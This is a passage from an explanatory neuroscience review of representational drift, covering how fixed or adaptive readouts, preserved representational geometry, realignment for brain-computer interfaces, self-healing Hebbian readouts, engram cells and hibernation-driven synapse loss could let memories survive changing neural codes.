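The researchers scored how closely drift aligned with the directions in which activity changes as the mouse moves along the maze (the coding directions), and with the directions in which activity varies between runs at the same place. The first score averaged 0.15, whereas random drift would exceed about 0.07 only one time in twenty. The second score was higher, at 0.36. Drift therefore mostly resembled the ordinary noise in the population, but it also disturbed the coding directions more than chance would predict.

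Most of the drift could still lie outside the coding directions. In the illustration, a score of 0.15 would mean that about 5.5% of the squared length of the change lies along the coding direction, compared with 1% by chance. These percentages do not carry over to the real population, because it encodes position in more than one direction, but they show how drift can lie mostly in null directions and still do more damage than random drift.

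The result can be reconciled with the success of the fixed decoder, which did better than random drift would allow, because the two analyses measure different things. The overlap score covers all the directions in which activity changes along the maze, but a decoder doesn't need all of them, because many neurons carry similar information. Fitting a decoder to many days probably favors the directions that drift happened to disturb least. The recordings of these mice lasted about two weeks, and Rule and colleagues expect that over a longer time the harmful part of drift would ruin any fixed readout.

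### How much the weights would have to change

A readout that could adjust a little would not have this problem. To find out how much adjustment it would need, Rule and colleagues fitted a separate decoder $M_d$ for each session but penalized differences between consecutive ones:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_d \lVert x_d - M_d^\top r_d \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_d \lVert M_{d+1} - M_d \rVert^2$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, each session gets its own best decoder. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the weights hardly change and the decoder approaches the fixed one. Accuracy improved rapidly once the weights could change by about 12% to 25% per session.

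This calculation uses all the sessions at once, so it gives the amount of change a brain would need but no way to make it. The researchers therefore also tried a simple learning rule called least mean squares, which adjusts the weights $w$ after every moment of recorded activity:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(x - w^\top r)\,r$$

The term in parentheses is the error in the current estimate, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the activity is (2, 0) and the true position is 1.2. The estimate is 1.0, so the error is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises to 0.54, while the second stays at 0.5 because its neuron was silent. The new estimate is 1.08. Each weight change depends only on the activity of that synapse's input and an error signal shared by all synapses, which makes the rule plausible for a real neuron.

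With this rule, the weights changed by about 8% to 10% per day, and the decoder was about as accurate as the fixed decoder fitted to all the sessions. A decoder that stopped learning after the first sessions got steadily worse. On the simulated random drift, the rule had to change the weights by 93% per day to reach the same accuracy, and at 10% per day it did worse than guessing. The structure of real drift therefore makes it much easier to track than random drift.

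The estimate for a real brain could be lower, since a neuron in the cortex receives at least ten times as many inputs as these decoders had. When the researchers pooled 1,238 neurons from different mice, changes of about 4% per day were enough. But because the neurons came from different brains, their drift cannot have the correlations between neurons that limit the benefit of a large population. Imaging shows that dendritic spines change volume at rates consistent with the 8% to 10% figure. The required plasticity is therefore feasible, but the spines may be changing for other reasons.

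The rule also needs the true position at every moment. Rule and colleagues suggest that a brain could get its error signals by comparing its activity with the outside world, or one circuit's predictions with another circuit's activity. They did not look for such signals in the recordings.

### Whether the brain uses such a readout

The fixed decoder shows that the parietal cortex contained a fairly stable signal, but not that the mouse's brain used it. The researchers found the decoder's weights by combining recordings from every session, whereas a mouse on the first day has no access to activity from the tenth. The mouse could find similar weights only if it had learned over many earlier days and if drift continued to leave the same directions mostly unchanged. Researchers can partly test this with existing recordings, by fitting a decoder to several early sessions and testing it on later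 ones.

Even a decoder that passed this test might pick up a signal that has no effect on behavior. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, trained mice to turn a wheel to report which visual pattern had more contrast. Movement-related activity appeared across the whole upper surface of the cortex. But when the researchers silenced different areas, only silencing the visual cortex or one frontal area biased the mice's choices, so there was no sign that the choices depended on the activity elsewhere.

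To find out which directions the brain uses, researchers would have to change the activity and measure what the animal does. In the first week, they could estimate a readout direction and a null direction, then use light to push the population's activity equally far along each on different runs. Only pushes along the readout direction should change the mouse's steering. Several weeks later, they would repeat the same pushes on the same neurons. If the brain's readout is fixed, the effects should be the same, even though the neurons' tuning has changed.

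Suppose a group of neurons fires mainly before left turns in the first week and has lost this preference by the fourth. If the readout is fixed, stimulating the group should bias the mouse to the left in both weeks. If the readout adjusts to the drifting code, the bias should shrink by the fourth week. If there is no bias in the first week, the brain may not have been using those neurons, or may have given them little weight because they were unreliable. The experiment would therefore need to include neurons with large weights in the multi-day decoder.

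Parts of this experiment are already feasible. *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* describes briefly silencing one visual area and recording the immediate effect on neurons in another, which measures influence directly instead of inferring it from correlations. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* reports using patterned light to activate chosen groups of neurons in the visual area LM. The activated group could be identified better than chance from the responses of other visual areas. Different patterns in one area can therefore have distinguishable effects downstream, as a readout subspace requires. An experiment on drift would also have to link those effects to behavior and repeat the measurements for weeks.

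*A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* cites evidence that the effects of repeated stimulation on behavior can fade over trials, and can even reverse depending on the animal's state. Researchers could mistake a fading effect for a sign that the readout had adjusted to drift. They could check for this by leaving some groups of neurons unstimulated until the final week. If stimulation no longer works on the groups used from the start but still works on comparable fresh ones, the mouse has probably adapted to the stimulation itself.

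## Preserved relations between patterns, and readers that adjust

A fixed readout can keep working if drift stays in null directions, which don't affect the readout's output. In a second proposal, drift does affect the output, but the activity patterns for different inputs change together, so the relations between them are preserved. These relations, called the representational geometry, are the distances and angles between the patterns, regardless of which neurons produce them.

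### What a rotation preserves

Suppose two neurons fire at the rates (4, 1) when a mouse is at place A and (2, 3) when it is at place B. The distance between the two patterns is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}$, or about 2.8. If the neurons then swap firing rates, the patterns become (1, 4) and (3, 2). Both neurons have changed their tuning, but the distance is still 2.8.

The same holds for any number of neurons and places. Let each column of a matrix $H$ hold the activity pattern for one place, and let drift turn $H$ into $RH$, where $R$ is a rotation or a reflection. Such matrices satisfy $R^\top R = I$, so

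$$(RH)^\top(RH) = H^\top R^\top R H = H^\top H$$

The entries of $H^\top H$ are the dot products of every pair of patterns, and they determine the patterns' lengths, angles and distances. In the example, the entries are 17, 11 and 13 both before and after the swap.

A fixed readout still fails. Suppose the mouse turns left when the weighted sum is above 2.5, and the weights are (1, 0). Before the swap, the sum is 4 at A and 2 at B, so the mouse turns left at A and right at B. After the swap, the sums are 1 and 3, so it makes the wrong turn at both places. Replacing the readout's weights $W$ with $WR^\top$ cancels the change in activity and restores the behavior, as in the two-layer linear network. The new weights are (0, 1), which give 4 and 2 again. Preserved geometry therefore guarantees that suitable weights exist, though something still has to find them. It also guarantees that they need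 be no larger than the old ones, so the readout does not become more sensitive to noise.

### The same maze with different neurons

*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* directly tests whether drift resembles a rotation. The researchers divided a figure-8 maze into 36 positions, calculated how similar the population activity was at every pair of positions, and compared the resulting tables across sessions. The average correlation between two tables was 0.957, falling only from 0.973 for neighboring sessions to 0.939 for the sessions furthest apart.

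The activity at any one position changed far more. Its correlation was 0.466 between neighboring sessions and 0.117 between the most distant ones. If part of the code were permanently stable, the correlation should level off above chance, but the researchers found no sign that it would.

Next they rotated or reflected one session's activity to match another's as closely as possible, which raised the average correlation between sessions from 0.334 to 0.979. The same procedure on shuffled data reached 0.497, so the flexibility of the fit explains some of the improvement but not most of it.

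The two results are less independent than they look, because if two sessions have the same table $H^\top H$, some matrix $R$ must turn one set of patterns into the other. The tables are also probably stable partly because neighboring positions in a maze produce similar activity in any code that varies smoothly. Shuffling the positions removes this similarity, so the shuffled data are a weak baseline.

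Preserved geometry also doesn't show that neurons coordinate their changes, because each entry of $H^\top H$ is a sum over all the neurons. If a thousand neurons each move their place fields independently, but the fields stay evenly spread and keep their typical width, the sums will hardly change. In *Self-healing codes*, Rule and O'Leary (2022) simulated drift in which each neuron changes independently and the population preserves its geometry on average.

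Neurons do change together in the 2023 model by Qin and colleagues. Their network learns to make the similarities between its activity patterns match the similarities between its inputs. If $X$ holds the inputs and $Y$ the network's activity, it reduces

$$\lVert X^\top X - Y^\top Y\rVert^2$$

Rotating $Y$ to $RY$ leaves this error unchanged, so rotations accumulate while learning corrects other changes, as in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model. The network uses Hebbian learning at its input synapses and the opposite rule between its neurons. The opposite rule discourages two neurons from responding to the same thing, so when one neuron's tuning changes, the others adjust. The model explains why the geometry would last despite noisy synapses.

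### A shift that all contexts share

A simpler kind of drift also preserves distances. If the patterns for all contexts move by the same amount $d$, the difference between any two of them stays the same:

$$(h_A + d) - (h_B + d) = h_A - h_B$$

If $d$ also lies in a null direction, a fixed readout can continue to tell the contexts apart.

Keinath, Mosser and Brandon looked for this pattern in the hippocampus in *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*. They familiarized five mice with two enclosures of different shapes, then also tested them in four intermediate shapes. They recorded in one enclosure a day for 32 days and followed 4,070 cells in CA1. They then plotted the sessions in two dimensions, placing those with similar place codes close together.

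On this map, sessions differed by enclosure along one direction and by date along another. The two directions were 85 to 100 degrees apart in every mouse. The team also estimated the direction of drift separately for each of the two familiar enclosures, and the estimates differed by only 4 to 24 degrees. Simulations reproduced this arrangement when all the enclosures shared the same drift, whereas drift specific to each enclosure pushed the enclosures outwards on the map in different directions.

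The researchers then tried to identify the enclosure used in a session by finding the most similar session in a six-day series from another time. This still worked well when the gap was 19 days or more, even though the best match had become less similar. They conclude that a downstream area could learn to recognize contexts and still recognize them weeks later, without further coordination with the hippocampus.

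That conclusion is plausible for telling six enclosures apart, which requires much less precision than finding a place within one. The right angle is weaker evidence, because the map preserves only the order of the similarities between sessions. An angle on the map is not an angle between two directions of firing, so the right angle does not show that drift lies in a null direction of any real readout.

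The geometry also changed somewhat. The codes for the two familiar enclosures were less alike in the last series of sessions than in the first, perhaps because the mice were still learning to tell the enclosures apart. Changes of this kind may be common when experience is uneven. For example, if the goggles that Bauer and colleagues used made the activity patterns for some orientations more distinct and those for others less distinct, a rotation of the patterns cannot reproduce that effect.

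### A ring of movie responses

In *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity* (2021), Xia, Marks and colleagues looked for preserved structure in visual cortex, where responses to movies drift considerably. Nine mice watched the same 30-second movie 30 times a week for five to seven weeks. A typical neuron responded in a few short bursts, with a median duration of about 0.7 seconds. The bursts happened at nearly the same moments in the movie every week, but their strength changed, and bursts from the same neuron could change differently.

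The researchers reduced the population activity to two dimensions. Because the movie repeated in a loop, the activity formed a ring, and each position on the ring corresponded to a moment in the movie. In eight of the ten groups of neurons they imaged, activity varied less along the ring than across it, so most of the variation did not make one moment look like another. A decoder fitted to the first week's positions on the ring was not significantly less accurate in later weeks.

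This decoder had an advantage the brain lacks, because the researchers calculated the two dimensions from all the weeks together. Neurons that had received only the first week's activity could not have calculated those dimensions in the same way.

The ring's geometry does not show which point is the start of the movie, because the distances between its points stay the same however far the ring turns. Xia and colleagues had to use the true times to find the starting point and the direction of travel. A readout based only on the geometry would have the same difficulty, and would need at least one landmark whose meaning was already known.

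When the researchers shuffled how bursts combined across neurons but kept each burst brief and precisely timed, activity still varied less along the ring than across it. The stable timing of the bursts is enough to explain that result. But the ring partly collapsed and the activity for different moments overlapped, so coordination between bursts seems to help keep the moments distinct.

Marks and Goard found that correlations between neurons changed with movies. This is compatible with a stable geometry for movies, because a rotation that preserves all the distances between patterns also changes which neurons fire together.

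### Realigning recordings made years apart

If the geometry is stable, researchers should be able to map today's activity onto an earlier day's and reuse that day's decoder. This is called realignment. The best-known demonstration is *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020). Six monkeys moved a handle from a central point to targets around it, some for up to two years. Electrodes recorded roughly 100 neurons at a time in areas that plan movements, carry them out or sense the position of the arm.

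The researchers first reduced each day's activity to a few dimensions that captured most of its variation, using ten for the primary motor cortex. They then matched reaches to the same target on two different days and found the linear transformations that made the two days' activity as similar as possible. They gave the transformed activity to a decoder they had fitted on another day.

In one monkey's motor cortex, realignment raised the similarity of activity between days from 38% to 93% of the similarity within a day. Decoders that predicted the hand's speed and direction worked almost as well on realigned activity from other days as on activity from the same day. Decoders that used the recorded neurons directly did much worse on other days.

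A flexible method can make unrelated recordings look similar, so the researchers ran several controls. Realignment worked much less well when they distorted the activity in a way that no linear transformation could undo. They also simulated neurons that responded only to the direction and speed of the hand, with tuning fitted to each day's recordings. These simulated populations aligned less closely than the real ones, so the stability did not come only from neurons following the same movements. Gallego and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which artificial networks accurately reproduced recorded muscle activity without developing internal activity like the monkeys', which suggests that consistent reaches did not guarantee stable population activity.

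This experiment is weaker evidence about drift than it may appear, because the electrodes picked up different neurons over time. Most of the change between days may therefore have been a change in the sample. Realignment would also have succeeded if every neuron in the motor cortex had kept its tuning for two years. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* (2026) reports that individual output neurons in the mouse motor cortex had remarkably stable activity during weeks 7 to 13 of the experiment. The realignment method allows stretching as well as rotation, so its success does not show that distances between patterns stayed the same.

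#### Brain-computer interfaces as a test

The decoder in a brain-computer interface, such as one that controls a cursor or a robotic arm, keeps the same weights until someone changes them, so it does not adjust when the neural code changes. Gallego and colleagues write that these devices typically get worse over weeks and months as the recorded activity changes. This decline can come from failing electrodes as well as from drift, as Kozai's study of the tissue around an electrode suggests.

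The researchers trained a classifier on the monkeys' planning activity to predict which of eight targets a monkey was about to reach for, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In one example, the classifier was right 73% of the time on the day it was trained. On another day it was right 23% of the time without realignment and 54% with it, so realignment recovered about three fifths of the loss. On average, realignment brought accuracy closer to the same-day level.

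These tests used stored recordings. Accuracy in live use might be better or worse, because a person who controls a cursor sees its errors and can compensate for them. The method was also supervised, because the researchers needed to know the target of each reach to match reaches across days. If a device used this method, its user would have to make known movements from time to time, though that may be less tiring than a full recalibration.

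Gallego and colleagues mention other methods that use only the statistics of the neural activity, but they do not measure how well such methods restore control. A method without labels would also have difficulty with a ring of eight evenly spaced targets, because the pattern looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees. It would have to use small differences between reaches, or the user's attempts to correct a misdirected cursor, to identify each target.

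### How a readout could repair itself

Engineers can refit a decoder if they know what the user was trying to do, but a downstream neuron in the brain often lacks that information. The learning rule that Rule and colleagues applied to the parietal recordings also required the mouse's true position. Rule and O'Leary asked how long a readout could follow a drifting code using only signals from inside the brain.

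The simulation had 100 neurons that encoded an animal's position on a circular track. Each neuron received a weighted mixture of stable signals about position, and the weights changed a little at random each day. The neurons also had homeostasis, a tendency to return to a normal level of activity. If a neuron fired too little, it became more sensitive, and its firing threshold adjusted too.

This produced place fields that stayed still for a while and then jumped. Homeostasis let a neuron fire mainly at the position where its input was strongest. Random changes in the weights moved the field to another position only once they made the input there stronger.

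Rule and O'Leary connected this population to readout neurons, each with its own initial preferred position, and added one mechanism at a time.

A readout neuron fires when many of its inputs are active together. If its input weights stay fixed while the inputs change their tuning, fewer inputs are active together at the neuron's preferred position, and it fires more weakly. Its preferred position hardly moves at first, because random changes are unlikely to bring the same inputs together somewhere else.

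Homeostasis can make the weakened neuron more sensitive, which restores its firing rate. This works while enough of the original inputs remain. After a large share of them have changed, little of the old signal is left to amplify. Some other position happens to drive the neuron more strongly, and homeostasis then builds a new field there, so the neuron is active again but represents a different position.

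**Hebbian learning.** The readout can do better if it changes its weights while its output is still mostly right. Rule and O'Leary used the rule

$$\Delta w \propto \delta\,\big(\langle x\,y\rangle - w\big) - \rho w$$

where $x$ is the activity of an input, $y$ is the activity of the readout neuron, and the angle brackets denote an average over all positions. The factor $\delta$ measures how far the variation in the neuron's firing has fallen below its normal level, and $\rho$ makes unused weights decay slowly.

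Suppose ten inputs, each with a weight of 1, are active at the readout neuron's preferred position, so the neuron receives a total of 10. One input loses its field there, and another input, with a weight of 0, gains one. The total falls to 9. The readout neuron still fires at that position, together with the new input, so the new input's weight grows while the old input's weight declines. Ten such replacements would reduce the total to 0 if the weights were fixed. Hebbian learning strengthens each new input before the next original one is lost, so the readout neuron can keep its preferred position even after all ten have been replaced.

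Here Hebbian learning preserves an existing association, because the readout's own output serves as the teaching signal. Neuroscientists usually describe Hebbian learning as a way to form new associations.

The teacher gradually becomes biased. In a simplified linear version of the model, each update multiplies the part of the readout that lies along a given direction of activity by

$$\frac{v}{v + k}$$

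where $v$ is the variance of the activity along that direction and $k$ is a constant that allows for drift. If $k$ is 1, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with a variance of 1 keeps 50%. After ten updates, the first has 35% left and the second 0.1%. Homeostasis brings the total back to normal, but by then the strong direction dominates. In the full simulation, many readout neurons eventually moved to the same few positions and the rest of the track lost its coverage.

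**Competition.** To prevent this, Rule and O'Leary divided each readout neuron's activity by the average of the whole readout population. In a brain, inhibitory neurons could do something similar. The division makes neurons that respond to the same position suppress one another, so they spread out again and cover the entire track. But nothing ties a neuron to its original position, and over a long time noise can cause two neurons to swap positions. A swap preserves the geometry of the readout population but makes its output wrong for anything further downstream.

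**Recurrent feedback.** The last addition is a set of connections among the readout neurons that records which of them normally fire together. In one version, the network compares the activity arriving from the drifting population, $y_f$, with its own prediction, $\hat y$, and adjusts its internal state $z$:

$$\tau\dot z = -z + A(y_f - \hat y)$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the readout neurons varied together before drift began. It amplifies errors along the directions that encode position and gives little weight to errors along other directions.

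Suppose three readout neurons respond most strongly to neighboring positions and normally fire together. If drift has weakened the input to the middle one, the connections from its neighbors can still raise its activity. Hebbian learning then uses this activity to strengthen the correct inputs to the middle neuron. The other neurons act as a reference, so one neuron's errors no longer accumulate uncorrected.

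Rule and O'Leary estimated how long each readout would last in a real animal by matching the drift in their simulation to recordings from three of the mice in the parietal experiment. The similarity between a neuron's current and original tuning declined with an average time constant of 45 days, and about 30% of the variation between days was unrelated to lasting drift. The readout was approximately stable for about 10 days with fixed weights. If it repaired itself once a day, it was approximately stable for a few months with Hebbian learning and homeostasis, and for more than a year with the recurrent connections.

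These figures assume daily repair and use 100 idealized neurons in place of the 10,000 or more synapses of a real neuron, so they are useful mainly for comparing the mechanisms. An untested prediction of the learning rule is that synapses change faster when a neuron's firing has moved away from its normal level.

In the longest-lasting version, the recurrent connections never changed during the simulations, so the readout could follow a drifting population only because another part of the network stayed fixed. An error-correcting process may therefore need a fixed component to measure errors against. Rule and O'Leary argue that fixed connections are a reasonable assumption, since some brain areas have fairly stable responses, but they do not explain how the brain would learn or update them.

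### Memories that exchange their neurons

Kalle Kossio and colleagues proposed a related model in 2021, in which no group of neurons has to stay the same. It represents each memory as an assembly, a group of neurons with strong connections to one another. When some members become active, they activate the rest. Noise and synaptic change cause neurons to leave one assembly and join another, until none of the original members remain.

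The memory survives because the exchange is gradual. Suppose an assembly of 100 neurons replaces five random members every week. Successive weeks share 95 members, but only about 36 of the original members remain continuously through 20 weeks, and the expected number after two years is below one. Whenever the assembly is active, the neurons that send signals to it or receive signals from it can strengthen their connections with its current members. The assembly therefore stays matched to its inputs and outputs, even though a researcher comparing the first week with the last would see no resemblance.

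*Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* extends this work with networks that learn from the relative timing of spikes. Of two networks that differed only in their learning rate, the one with the lower rate had assemblies that kept their members, while the other had assemblies whose members were all eventually replaced. Researchers could still identify each changing assembly by following it over short intervals. The paper also describes drift caused by changes in the spontaneous firing rate, which make assemblies temporarily overlap.

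There is some evidence of similar exchanges in people. *Flexibility of functional neuronal assemblies supports human memory* describes recordings of about 30 minutes in which neurons moved into and out of groups that fired together. The overall turnover, measured by steady rises or falls in a neuron's participation, was 21%, significantly more than in shuffled data. Half an hour is far too short to show that a group survives the replacement of all its neurons, and some neurons that left may have returned later.

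Assemblies suit separate memories, such as those of two different frightening events. Activity that drifts slightly from an assembly's usual pattern returns to it. A mouse's position on a track, however, varies continuously, and the network must be able to represent every position. Rule and O'Leary designed their readout for this case. A network that pulled every pattern towards a few fixed patterns would lose the positions in between, which is how their version with Hebbian learning alone eventually fails.

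The lasting structure also differs between the models. In the assembly model, strong connections within a group keep the memory together while its members change. In the most durable self-healing readout, a fixed set of connections preserves the relations between neurons. In both cases, no single drifting neuron has to keep its role, but some relation has to last long enough to guide the next repair.

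### What these schemes need

A readout can retrain on its own output only while that output is mostly correct, so drift between repairs must be small. In the standard simulations, the code underwent about 5% of a complete reorganization between repairs. With recurrent feedback, the readout remained stable at somewhat faster rates but failed when the change between repairs reached about 25%.

Sudden changes in single neurons are not a problem in themselves. Rule and O'Leary got similar results when one neuron at a time jumped to a new tuning and when all the neurons changed gradually. A large change in many neurons at once would be harder to follow. If hippocampal drift occurs mainly between visits, as GoodSmith and colleagues suggest, the important measure is how much of the code changes from one visit to the next, not the average rate per day.

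Redundancy helps a reader adjust to drift. If ten neurons signal the same position and one changes, the reader can use the other nine to learn its replacement. With only one such neuron, the reader would have no correct signal left to learn from. Noise that many neurons share weakens this protection, as it does for a fixed readout. Rule and O'Leary acknowledge the problem but expect the much larger number of neurons in a real brain to make up for it.

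**Regular reactivation.** Hebbian learning needs the inputs and the readout to be active together. If an animal does not visit a maze for months while the code continues to drift, the readout cannot adjust at each intermediate step and may no longer work with the new code. The brain could avoid this by reactivating the relevant patterns during sleep or rest. Rule and O'Leary say that their internal model would need this kind of rehearsal or replay, and that correction fails when reactivation is too rare.

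Researchers could test this condition by training mice in a maze, keeping them out of it for several weeks while disrupting replay in some of them, and then testing them all in the maze again. If drift continues during the break and the readout depends on replay to keep up, the mice without replay should make more errors on their first runs. The researchers would also have to show that the disruption had not damaged the original memory, for instance by testing other mice after a break too short for much drift. They could also examine the mice that still tried to escape from a shock-paired odor after 16 days, because the piriform code for that odor had drifted and the mice may have had little chance to practice.

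The readout needs some signal that its weights are out of date. A fall in its firing rate is one, but homeostasis can restore the rate while the neuron responds to the wrong position. Disagreement with other readout neurons is more informative, and in the version with recurrent feedback it keeps neurons from swapping positions.

Even this version can miss an error that all the readout neurons share. On the circular track, the entire readout slowly rotated, so every neuron's preferred position moved a little further round. The neurons remained consistent with one another, their firing rates were normal, and the distances between their patterns did not change. Only a signal tied to the outside world, such as a landmark or a reward in the wrong place, could reveal the shift. A T-shaped maze did not have this problem, because its geometry does not allow such a gradual rotation.

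## Whether some neurons, synapses or signals stay fixed

A simpler explanation of stable behavior is that drift affects only part of the brain, and the rest stores the memory unchanged. Daniel Dombeck, whose team found drift in a virtual maze with constant smells and sounds, told IFLScience that neuroscientists have debated for about a decade whether a memory stays in specific neurons or moves across a population of them. Researchers have looked for stability in cells, in synapses, and in the exact timing of spikes, which calcium imaging is too slow to measure.

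### Switching a memory's cells on and off

The case for fixed cells rests mainly on engram experiments, in which researchers label the neurons that are active while an animal learns. Zaki and Cai (2024) explain in *Memory engram stability and flexibility* that intense firing raises the calcium inside a neuron, which leads it to switch on genes called immediate early genes. Researchers alter mice so that a cell that switches on one of these genes, often the gene for the protein Fos, also makes a second protein. They typically use a drug to limit the labeling to a period around the training. Depending on what the second protein does, they can later find the labeled cells under a microscope, make them fire, or silence them.

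In one early experiment, many of the amygdala neurons that were active when mice learned a fear were active again when the mice recalled it. The more of these neurons became active again, the stronger the fear. Later experiments tested whether such neurons help cause recall. In one, researchers labeled hippocampal neurons while mice learned to associate a place with electric shocks. Silencing the labeled neurons during a later test disrupted recall. In another, researchers activated such neurons while mice were in a place where nothing bad had happened to them, and the mice behaved as if they were afraid.

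Silencing the cells gives better evidence than stimulating them that they still take part in ordinary recall, because stimulation makes a cell fire whether or not it would have fired by itself. Stimulation can therefore revive a memory that the animal cannot retrieve on its own. Zaki and Cai describe this for memories from infancy, which adult mice normally cannot recall. When researchers labeled the cells that were active during an infant mouse's experience and activated them in adulthood, the memory returned. The Scientist describes a similar result with a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. Mice that received it shortly after training forgot their fear of a cage, but the fear came back when researchers reactivated the labeled cells.

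These results are hard to reconcile with drift. If the cells that were active during learning hold the memory, they should keep taking part in it, but only about a quarter of the place cells in the Stanford experiment had a place field again five days later.

### How labeled cells and drift could coexist

Part of the conflict is about how much overlap counts as stability. Suppose an experimenter labels the 20% of neurons in a region that are active during training, and 20% of the region's neurons are active during recall. By chance, 20% of the labeled cells would be active at recall. If the experimenter finds that 40% are, that is good evidence of a trace in those cells, but the other 60% of the labeled cells are inactive. The same data could therefore be used as evidence for an engram or for drift.

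Labeling may also pick out unusual cells, because a neuron can fire during an experience without switching on the gene. Zaki and Cai describe one study in which hippocampal cells that made Fos fired more in bursts and had less stable place fields than other cells. In another study, such cells had highly stable place fields and tended to fire together. If the second result is typical, engram experiments select a stable minority from a drifting population. If the first result is typical, the labeled cells may store some information about the experience, but probably not a fixed map of the place.

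Drift might also depend on how much an animal needs its memory. In the experiments that separated time from experience, mice ran back and forth on a familiar track with water at both ends, which requires little memory. Zaki and Cai contrast these with an odor-task study in which activity in the secondary motor cortex changed while mice were learning and became highly stable once they were experts. Van der Veldt and colleagues' definition of drift would exclude the change during learning, so the stability afterwards is more relevant. The piriform cortex is a counterexample, because pairing an odor with shocks did not slow drift there.

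The hippocampus may also need no permanent carrier because it may hold memories only temporarily. Stanford University's *Brain connections last as long as the memories they store* explains that disrupting a mouse's hippocampus within about a month of learning erases the memory, while later disruption spares it because the neocortex has taken over. This account is contentious, but Zaki and Cai cite a finding that supports an early role for the cortex. Blocking cortical activity during learning had no apparent effect on recall days later but impaired it after weeks. Cortical cells may therefore be part of a memory from the start and become necessary only later.

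The wiring of the hippocampal engram changes over time. Carboncopies Foundation's *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry* (2025) presents a study of this by Ko and colleagues, who start from the observation that memories of events lose precision as they age. When a memory loses precision, performance changes too, so some of the reorganization may be forgetting rather than drift.

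Zaki and Cai suggest that a memory may not need a particular set of cells, as long as the active population produces an output that a downstream area can interpret. The assembly model, in which neurons gradually join and leave a group, would allow this. In that model, activating the labeled cells would work while enough of them were still connected to the group. Researchers could test this by activating the labeled cells after longer and longer delays. If the group's membership changes completely, activation should eventually fail even though the mouse still remembers.

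### Mice that lost half of their synapses

Synapses could preserve a memory even if the cells' firing changed. The traditional candidates are the synapses on the largest dendritic spines. Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, studied what happens to a memory when a large share of the synapses disappears. They put mice into a hibernation-like state by activating a particular set of neurons, a method Takeshi Sakurai's group introduced in 2020. *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), a statement from Sakurai's institute, WPI-IIIS, reports that firing rates fell by roughly 70% and that more than half of the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared.

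Before they spent two days in this state, some mice had learned that a particular setting came with a mild shock to the paws, and others had learned where to find sugar pellets in a maze. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* reports that afterwards the mice froze in the shock setting and found the food as easily as before. Lin and colleagues also measured freezing in a neutral setting, which helps to separate memory of a place from general fearfulness. Kazumasa Tanaka, who led the research, told Live Science that mice that had hibernated behaved no differently from those that had not, and that recall improved in some tests. The experiments concerned the early period in which a memory depends on the hippocampus, so a copy in the cortex is unlikely to explain the result.

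Large and small spines were equally likely to disappear, whereas ordinary turnover mainly removes small ones. Two arrangements of synapses survived unusually often. One was the multi-synaptic bouton, an ending through which one neuron sends signals to spines on several others. *How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, 2026) calls the survivors "connection hubs". The other was a cluster of neighboring synapses on a dendrite, all linking neurons in the same engram.

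To test whether these arrangements mattered, the researchers compared the hibernating mice with mice given long anesthesia and a drug that blocks the strengthening of synapses. The anesthetized mice also lost many synapses, but their clusters broke up and their memory did not survive. This fits the idea of a core made of clusters, but the treatments differed in other ways that could have affected memory, and Lin told GEN that the team had "not yet proven a causal link". The anesthetized mice may also have kept a trace they could not reach, like the mice that recovered their fear of a cage. Activating the anesthetized mice's labeled cells would help show whether the memory was gone.

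Regrowth could also explain why the hibernating mice remembered. GEN reports that many of the lost spines reappeared at the same places on the dendrites, so the mice may have relied on synapses that had regrown by the time of the test, with the surviving synapses playing no special part. Something would then have to mark where the missing synapses belonged. The perineuronal net, a lattice around some neurons with gaps that synapses mostly fill, might do this. *Perineuronal nets affect memory and learning after synapse withdrawal* discusses a proposal that these nets encode long-term memory, partly because they are relatively stable. But the nets mainly surround inhibitory neurons, so it is doubtful that they explain spines regrowing on excitatory ones.

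*Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) complicates the idea that a memory is stored in the connections among the neurons that were active when it formed. Researchers labeled neurons that were active during learning and reconstructed their connections with an electron microscope. These neurons showed no strong preference for connecting to one another. They had gained connections through multi-synaptic boutons, whether or not the receiving neurons had been active with them. This supports a role for the boutons in learning but doesn't explain how they would preserve the content of one memory and not another. The clusters could still matter if the few connections among a memory's neurons tend to lie close together.

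Hibernation might also improve memory enough to hide some damage. *Torpor enhances synaptic strength and restores memory performance* reports that a single natural bout of torpor, a state of low metabolism shorter than hibernation, caused no loss of synapses in mice and improved their memory of a frightening place. If artificial hibernation has a similar benefit, unchanged performance does not prove that the lost synapses were unnecessary.

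The experiment also bears on the causes of drift. Lin and colleagues found that the hippocampal activity associated with the memories remained intact, even though two days of hibernation removed more synapses than four days of turnover did in the mice that Pfeiffer and colleagues imaged. That is surprising if synapse turnover makes codes drift. The location of the new spines may explain why the activity survived. A neuron that regrows a spine in the old place may recover its old input, while a spine that appears elsewhere is more likely to bring in a new one.

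### Spike timing in the visual cortex

A signal can also be stable while the usual measure of it drifts. Most drift studies count a neuron's spikes over a second or more, which discards their timing. For example, one neuron might fire its first spike 40 milliseconds after a picture appears, and another might fire its first 15 milliseconds after that. Over two weeks, the first neuron's count might fall from six spikes to two while the second's rises from three to seven. If the two neurons still started firing in the same order, a downstream cell that responds to that order would respond as before.

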